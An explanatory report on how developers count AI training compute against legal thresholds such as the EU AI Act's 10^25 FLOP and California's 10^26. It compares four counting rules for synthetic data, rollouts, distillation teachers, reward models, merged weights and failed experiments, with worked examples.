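# Estimating AI training compute for regulatory compliance, and how far it can be understated

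## What training compute is and which legal duties depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in Europe, the United States and South Korea have included training compute thresholds in their AI rules. Developers whose models exceed a threshold have extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks or reporting safety incidents. Developers count the operations themselves, usually by estimating, and the result depends on which work they include and how they calculate it.

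### The vocabulary

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI models mostly work with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP measures work done. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the count because engineers often write it as "FLOPS". Lawyers sometimes use that spelling for the count, as in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

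The thresholds in AI law apply to the total FLOP used in training, however long the training takes. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip at full speed would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand of them would need under 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak speed.

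A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. In the forward pass, the model processes tokens and makes a prediction, typically of the next token. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error so that it can adjust them all slightly. The two passes together take roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

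Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to specialise the model or change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

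Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. Distillation means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains abilities that the stronger model's developer already used compute to produce.

### Why legislators chose compute

Lawmakers wanted a test that would identify the few most capable models, ideally before anyone could use them, but capability is hard to write into a statute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, conclude that a precise list of qualifying capabilities and tasks is not feasible. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily.

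Developers can also estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, because they must reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total afterwards.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Compute is also quantifiable, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They considered it the best metric then available for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and did not want regulators to choose safety measures based on compute alone. They wanted the threshold to act as a first filter, complemented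 by more detailed evaluations and risk assessments.

Training compute can understate or overstate a model's capability. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a distilled model can be stronger than its own training compute suggests. A narrow system can also use a lot of compute without becoming broadly capable. The European Commission, which also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Compute can serve as a first filter even if it is only loosely linked to risk, but it works much less well if developers measure it differently and report the results in the same unit.

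### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | "Integer or floating-point"? | Names later fine-tuning? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission guidelines under the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text: an indicative sign of a general-purpose model | Floating-point only | The guidelines' annex sets the counting rule | In use; not legally binding |
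| EU: AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25: presumed high-impact capabilities, hence systemic risk | Floating-point only | Not in the article, which has "cumulative"; recital 111 names it | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Yes, with reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since 1 January 2026 |
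| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Yes, on California's model | Yes, on California's model | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree | 10^26 or more, with further conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | Floating-point only | No; "cumulative" | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
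| US: Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Yes | No | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

Under the American texts, a developer cannot lower its compute count by moving part of its training to integer arithmetic, which some chips perform faster. The EU provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, mentions only floating-point operations, so a literal reading excludes integer operations.

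The definitions also differ in how they treat later training. California's counts the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. Executive Order 14110 did not mention later training, which left it open to argument whether a model that finished pre-training just under the threshold could cross it later. The EU article uses only the word "cumulative". A recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of an EU law, adds fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and the Commission's guidelines explain in more detail which activities count.

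The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 applied only where the compute cost more than $100 million, and it had a separate clause for models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments brought its definitions close to California's.

The duties also differ. Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. South Korea requires risk assessment and mitigation throughout the system's life, along with arrangements for monitoring safety incidents. The US executive order required developers to tell the federal government about their training runs and the results of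 their safety tests, until President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

Neither EU figure has changed since July 2025, though there has been constant pressure to change the higher one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) cites an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to a change by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

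The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 51. The amending text, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act. The Commission adopts such acts itself, as secondary law, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Mayer Brown still gave the lower figure, 10^23, as current on 30 July 2026. The firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the European Commission's page dates them 18 July 2025.

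### What crossing the EU lines triggers

The lower threshold helps determine whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data, which means about 17 trillion tokens at six operations per parameter per token. The Commission had first proposed a lower figure for consultation. It raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover. The threshold is still a rule of thumb, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below it.

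Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the computational resources they used, and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions.

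Above 10^25 FLOP, that exemption no longer applies and the provider has heavier duties. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classes models with those capabilities as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce risks across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse.

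#### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the class. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission asks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, parameter count and training data. Safety measures do not support the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with strong mitigations still poses the risks they address.

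The comparison is with "the most advanced models", which improve every few months. A provider whose model is well over 10^25 FLOP might therefore have a decent case if the leading models are now far more advanced. The Commission also looks at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so reporting a lower figure helps even a provider that openly admits to being over it.

The duties apply from when the model meets the condition, and filing arguments does not suspend them. They continue if the Commission rejects the arguments and end when it informs the provider that it has accepted them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

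#### Designation below the line

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as part of the class if it judges that the model matches the leading models in capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's listed criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

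The European Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold without notifying it. When a model is designated for its capabilities, the extra duties apply from the day the provider learns of the decision, but when the provider failed to notify, they apply from the date the model first met the condition. The Commission notes that such a provider may also be fined. A developer that conceals a crossing can therefore have months of unmet obligations by the time its model is designated.

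#### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties carried no fines for the first year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows the penalties chapter applying from August 2025 without the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

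The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts compute differently should expect to defend its method.

Fines are unlikely to be the first step. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers where discussion is not enough, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour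 Demain. The signatories point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute.

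## Deciding which computation to include

A developer first has to decide which computation to count. For the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the starting point is recital 111 of the AI Act. Under the recital, cumulative training compute includes the computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

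The examples cover the ordinary cases but not the hard ones. Developers intend almost everything they do to make a model more capable, including experiments that fail, so a strict test of intent would include most of a laboratory's work. Distillation is even harder to classify. If a developer uses a strong model it trained last year to teach a smaller one, the strong model's training clearly helped, but the developer did not carry it out for that purpose. The words "prior to deployment" are also hard to apply to models that developers keep training after release. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledges that a precise and exhaustive list is not feasible, because the methods are so varied and change so quickly.

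### Four counting rules and their authors

Four groups have written more detailed rules, and they disagree. The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts. The annex lists exclusions, which the Commission may change as technology develops. As the enforcer, the Commission wants conditions that providers can check easily. Its rule is the only one of the four with official weight.

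The annex is easy to misread near the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The wider, cumulative count applies when a provider assesses whether its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, so generating synthetic data counts towards the higher threshold but not the lower one. The answers on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk blur this distinction by describing both thresholds in terms of "cumulative compute".

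The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from May 2024, gives the industry's view. The Forum's members are leading AI developers, the companies that would have to count the compute and meet the resulting duties. Much of the brief concerns what to leave out, such as approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It does not mention synthetic data, distillation or reward models.

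The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, obtained a third rule from outside experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes including by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model. Lennart Heim, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with the same main title. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's position. The expert pool that produced it also advised on the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines differ from the study on several points.

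For doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Under a proposed significance rule, a developer need not track minor operations in detail if they add up to less than 20% of total training compute. The 20% threshold is based on a comparison of two standard ways of estimating compute, which left an error of about 18% even after averaging. The rationale is that there is little point in tracking items smaller than that error. A regulator could still require developers to count a particular technique that raised concerns about risk.

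Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count the whole project, including work that never changes the final model's parameters. They criticise the Forum's brief for letting developers omit substantial parts of their work. They would exempt open resources that a developer obtains free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and the institute funds fellowships for Casper and Bailey. Erben and Heim gave feedback on the paper, although their study proposes a much narrower count.

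### The rules compared

| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count | Count, except training done only to reduce risks to society |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Not covered | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Not covered | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
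| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Not covered | Leave out | Leave out if free from others; count the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a distillation teacher | Leave out | Not covered | Leave out | Count, unless it is someone else's open model |
| Running the teacher | Count if its output is private | Not covered | Count for soft labels; leave out for reusable text | Count |
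| Training a reward model | Leave out | Not covered | Leave out, unless the two models train each other | Count |
| Evaluations | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Not covered | Leave out | Count, except tests for risks to society |
| Merged or reused weights | Count the compute behind all of them | Count all if the developer then trains them together | Merged: add up, with any shared base once. Assembled: largest model only | Count, except other people's open weights |

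Some of these entries are inferred from a general principle, because the authors did not discuss every item by name. Casper and colleagues would also count abandoned experiments and recomputation, which the Commission and the Forum leave out.

### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, including data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

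This can change the total a great deal. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter, while training on a token takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the model in training, training once on 10 samples takes as much computation as generating 30. For this part of the work, the Commission's count is then equivalent to generating 130 samples, more than four times the count for training alone. The difference is larger if the generator is the larger model.

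Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate any of the 100. They argue that reusable data can serve any number of training runs and resembles human-written text, which adds no compute under any of these rules. An auditor would struggle to tell which examples in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. They also object to having different rules for a company that generates its data and one that buys it, since both train on it.

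The practical arguments are reasonable, but the study acknowledges that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. An EU provider that followed the study on this point would be relying on a policy proposal that conflicts with both the recital and the regulator's stated reading of it. The objection about bought data is also weaker against the Commission's rule, because the annex distinguishes private from public data and has no exception for purchases. A buyer of private synthetic data therefore apparently has to include the compute used to generate it. If the supplier does not disclose that figure, the buyer may have to estimate it, which Casper and colleagues suggest doing from context and the market price of compute.

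The European Commission's rule excludes public synthetic data, whoever generated it, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This is sensible for text scraped from the web, where nobody can trace every paragraph to its source, but less so for a dataset that the developer generated and published itself, since the developer knows where it came from. To address this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count resources that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

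### Rollouts and the AlphaGo Zero example

Rollouts are also model-generated data, but the model generates them for its own training, and they change as it improves. The European Commission's annex does not name them, but its general rule plainly covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. The reasoning about discarded samples suggests that low-scoring rollouts count too. Erben and colleagues include rollouts under their second question, because the rollouts depend on the model's current state.

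Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. At each position, its neural network suggested promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search then explored how the game might continue and produced a better suggestion. Training adjusted the network towards the improved suggestion, and the stronger network then played more games.

Most of the computation went into the search. Erben and colleagues use an estimate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would therefore capture less than 0.2% of the total. They include the search because its results were tailored to the network's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

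AlphaGo Zero only played Go, so the AI Act's thresholds for general-purpose models would not apply to it. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have a similar loop, but the ratio of generation compute to training compute is usually much less lopsided. If a developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation adds about a third to the training compute. If it trains on one token in ten, generation uses more than three times as much compute as training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after pre-training, a far larger share than had been usual. As that share grows, how rollouts are counted affects the total more.

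### Distillation teachers

A teacher model uses compute twice, when a developer trains it and when it generates material for the student. The European Commission confirms in its Service Desk answers that a provider must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. The Commission excludes the teacher's training even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model.

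Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training. They leave out the computation used to generate the teacher's text, which they regard as reusable. But they count the forward passes that produce soft labels, because they consider these specific to one training process. Soft labels are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, and they give the student more information than the chosen token alone. The distinction is shaky, because a developer could store the soft labels from a fixed teacher and use them again for another student with the same vocabulary. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation still needs separate treatment.

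Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 300 billion parameters processes the same tokens to supply soft labels, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer had to include that, the total would be nearly six times the threshold. If the teacher had instead generated the 10 trillion tokens as reusable text, Erben and colleagues would count only the student's 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

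Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model, unless the teacher was someone else's open model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, excluding the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues see this as a warning of what developers could do under a rule that exempts teachers.

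If a teacher model's full training compute counted toward each of its students, the same compute could be counted dozens of times, because one teacher can train dozens of students. A very small student would also have a huge total, even if it learned only a little. Erben and colleagues considered attributing part of an auxiliary model's compute to the model it helped to train. They concluded that nobody has a reliable way to convert the resulting improvement into a share of the compute, even with full information about how the developer trained both models. The European Commission's exclusion at least avoids this problem.

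### Reward models and the Tülu example

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the rollouts and a value function predicts how well an unfinished rollout will turn out. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train both. It does not specifically mention the compute used to run them, but that compute seems to fall under the general rule because their outputs shape the parameter updates.

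Erben and colleagues generally agree about training: for a fixed preference model, they would count the compute used to run it but not to train it. They make an exception for models that train each other, and would count the training of both. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one model produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. By the same logic, they might include a value function that learns alongside the main model, though the Commission explicitly leaves it out.

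To show how their rule works in practice, they apply it to Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour better answers without a separate reward model in the training loop. The process starts with a capable model that has already been through pre-training and fine-tuning. A fixed copy of it serves as the reference model. The developers then take these steps:

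1. They give a set of prompts to the reference model and to several outside models, and collect the answers.
2. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores the answers for usefulness.
3. The developers select pairs consisting of a more useful and a less useful answer.
4. The reference model calculates how probable it finds each answer in the pairs.
5. The model in training does the same, and the training software uses the difference to adjust its parameters in favour of the better answers.

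Erben and colleagues leave out the first three steps because other developers could reuse the prompts, answers, scores and pairs. They count the training itself and the reference model's forward pass, which is useful only for this model. Together these take eight operations per parameter per token. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the underlying model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much.

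The disagreement over synthetic data makes almost no difference here. Even if the developers had generated ten times as many tokens as they trained on, using a model of the same size, that would have added about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a negligible fraction of the total. A developer in this position can reasonably skip the detailed accounting.

The study's treatment of the answers is harder to reconcile with its treatment of AlphaGo Zero. Erben and colleagues class Tülu's answers as reusable, even though some came from the model's own reference copy, but they count the positions that AlphaGo Zero generated by playing itself. The main difference is that the reference copy stays fixed, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept changing. Reinforcement learning on large batches falls somewhere between, because a developer can generate many rollouts from one version of a model and train on them later. If the test is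 whether the model generating the data stays fixed, the total could depend on how often the developer generates new rollouts from an updated version.

Tülu's preference training raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The paper calls this gain marginal, but warns that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities with very little compute. It would therefore allow regulators to demand details of a technique even when it falls far below the 20% threshold.

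### Evaluations and safety training

Evaluations can use a lot of compute, particularly when a model attempts long tasks many times. The European Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), from training compute. If a developer turns failures found in testing into training examples, the process is no longer purely diagnostic. The compute used to generate those failures has contributed to the model and should count under the general rule.

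Casper and colleagues would count the compute used in many evaluations because developers repeatedly train, test and retrain until they have the model they want. They would exclude tests for risks to society, such as threats to national security, and training done only to reduce such risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They do not want a compute threshold to discourage safety work.

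Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption for safety training. They argue that the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable, and that developers often cannot separate the effects. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require an auditable justification for every exemption. The European Commission's annex has no exemption for safety training that updates the model's parameters. Since such training usually takes far less compute than pre-training, a general exemption would help most developers little and give the regulator another claim to check.

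### Merged and reused weights

Developers sometimes build a model from weights (parameters) they already have. They can average the weights of several models (merging), use trained models as components of a larger one, or start a new training run from existing weights.

The European Commission includes the compute used to produce all the weights in each of these cases. The Frontier Model Forum also adds up the compute of independently trained models if a developer combines them and then trains the result further. It keeps separate totals for models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter.

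When models are merged, Erben and colleagues count each unique piece of training once. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, makes two specialised versions at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages them. The merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with the base counted once. Averaging several snapshots from a single training run adds only the small amount of compute used for the averaging. Erben and colleagues worry that even this method gives too high a total, because merged models tend to gain less capability than their combined compute would lead one to expect.

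Erben and colleagues disagree with the European Commission about how to count compute when a developer combines trained models into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the component networks, called experts, process each token. In their example, ten models each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They reason that combining existing models uses abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create new ones.

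The authors recognise that developers could hide compute this way and suggest that regulators reconsider if they see signs of it. The study is also inconsistent. If a developer trains separate text and image models and fuses them before release, the authors add up the compute. It is not obvious why these should count in full while ten text models count as one. The Commission's rule can overstate how capable an assembled model is, but it gives the same result however the developer describes the parts.

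### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. If every fine-tuned version made its creator a provider under the AI Act, thousands of small companies would have duties meant for model developers. The European Commission therefore treats the modifying company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

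If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

These substitute figures are usually stricter than the main rule. If the original model was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it meets the criterion, while a company that cannot find out meets it at a quarter of that amount. Developers that keep their training compute secret can therefore subject companies that build on their models to a stricter limit.

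Tülu's preference training, at 5 × 10^20 FLOP, would have needed to be about 27,000 times larger to meet the criterion on its own. The European Commission says that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A company that does qualify needs to document only the changes it made and any new training data, according to the Commission's general questions and answers.

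The one-third criterion concerns who becomes a provider, and a provider still has to count the original model's compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification uses more than one third of the original compute, and under the annex's rule on reused weights the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

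Casper and colleagues would let a company that downloads an open model from an unrelated developer exclude the compute used to train it. They exempt such models partly because their compute is often impossible to trace, and partly because everyone already has access to them. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, so they could not split a project and each report only a share. Casper and colleagues also note that modest further training can substantially change what a highly capable model can do, and suggest that regulators may want a separate rule for open models already over a threshold. The one-third criterion has a serious weakness here, because it measures how much work a company did and may miss a small modification with a large effect. The Commission made the criterion only indicative, which gives it some discretion in such cases.

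A different rule applies when a provider modifies its own model. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, all versions that the provider develops from one large pre-training run are a single model, however it brands them. An April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model once it used enough compute, which for models with systemic risk meant a third of the legal threshold.

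As a result, a product that a company launches as a new model may legally be a version of an old one. If the underlying model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the August 2027 deadline may still apply. The European Commission notes that telling a new model from a new version may require technical training details that the provider has not published.

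## Experiments, failed runs and abandoned branches

Much of the compute used to develop a model goes to experiments before the main training run, work lost when a run fails, and versions that developers abandon. This compute doesn't directly train the final model, and most counting rules exclude it, even though it can be several times the compute of the final run.

### What developers run besides the final training

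A typical experiment is an ablation, in which a developer trains two models that differ in one respect and compares them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. In its standard test, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100 chips about a day and a half. Each such run used about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.14% of the main run's compute. Each test on the full-size model used 100 billion tokens and about 0.9% of the main run's compute.

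To test a data mixture, the developer keeps the design fixed and varies the proportions of web text, mathematics and code. In scaling experiments, it trains a series of increasingly large models to predict how a much larger one will perform. If the planned model is very large, developers often test a smaller stand-in. Some ablations for Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, used a model with 3 billion.

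In Hugging Face's experience, a developer can safely reject a change that makes a small model worse, but a change that improves a small model may not help a large one. Developers therefore have a reason to repeat promising tests at larger scale. According to its V3 technical report (2024), DeepSeek tested two design changes by training models with and without each change, at two sizes. It trained each of the larger models, which had about 21 billion active parameters, on more than 500 billion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the eight runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of the total for V3's final training run.

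Runs also fail, as when Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after about 1 trillion tokens because of an unforeseen problem. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), a sixth of the main run's 276,480. Ablations and debugging together used 58% as many GPU-hours as the main run.

### What the rules leave out

Under the European Commission's annex, providers need not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Because of the word "only", the exclusion does not cover compute that also improves the model in another way.

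The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out "discarded versions or branches", because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches and failed experiments. They see such work as advancing the field in general, like earlier research that a developer benefits from without counting its compute.

Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several models with different setups and keep the best one. They consider the rejected models an integral part of development, and argue that leaving them out gives developers a reason to move work into exempt categories.

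#### Testing the reason and the objection

The Forum's reason is correct about the weights, but information from experiments still reaches the final model through the developer's choices. The learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters), the data mixture and the design may take only a page to write down. Experiments help the developer choose these well, which lets the final run reach a given level of capability with fewer operations.

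This does not mean the experiments should count. One company might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to find a good recipe and then train a model with 8 × 10^24. A second company could then read the published recipe and train an identical model. A full count gives 2.8 × 10^25 for the first model and 8 × 10^24 for the second, although the two have the same capabilities and pose the same risks. The final run is therefore the better proxy for capability, while the full count better reflects the developer's resources. A full count also requires dividing research compute among all the models that benefit from it, which Casper and colleagues accept will leave grey areas.

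The exclusion is harder to defend when the developer is choosing between finished models. If it trains ten full-size models from different random starting points and releases the best, it may learn nothing reusable from the other nine. The Forum would still exclude them. The European Commission counts discarded synthetic samples, which suggests that the discarded models should count too, but the annex does not extend that reasoning to whole models. A provider could also claim that its staff learned something from comparing the models, though the claim would be weak if they learned only which one scored highest.

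The phrase "by humans" also causes a difficulty with neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs and picks one. If the program passes its choice straight to the final run, no human has learned anything, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply and the search would count under the general rule. The total would then depend on whether an engineer or a program read the results, which is hard to justify and may not be what the Commission intended.

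The compute used to generate failed synthetic data is also counted all or nothing. If a developer generates a batch of private data, finds it useless and deletes it all, none of the compute counts, but if it keeps 1% of the batch for training, the compute for the whole batch counts.

### How much compute the exclusion covers

The best evidence about a leading developer comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI relied on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread research spending over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the research figure. The total is approximate because the press reports drew on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

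*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending. It makes similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

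Open developers provide more detailed records, though for smaller models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) examines Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Building the models took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82% went to development, including ablations, failed runs and searches for good training settings.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to break down the compute used for Moshi, a speech model from the research laboratory Kyutai. The final runs took less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went on ablations and safety analyses that Kyutai ran to check its choices, write its paper and prepare the release.

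| Developer or model | Unit | Final training as a share of the total | Total divided by final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Dollars | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 18% | About 5 |
| Moshi: main speech model | GPU-hours | About 2.5% | About 40 |
| Moshi: underlying language model | GPU-hours | About 15% | 6.5 |
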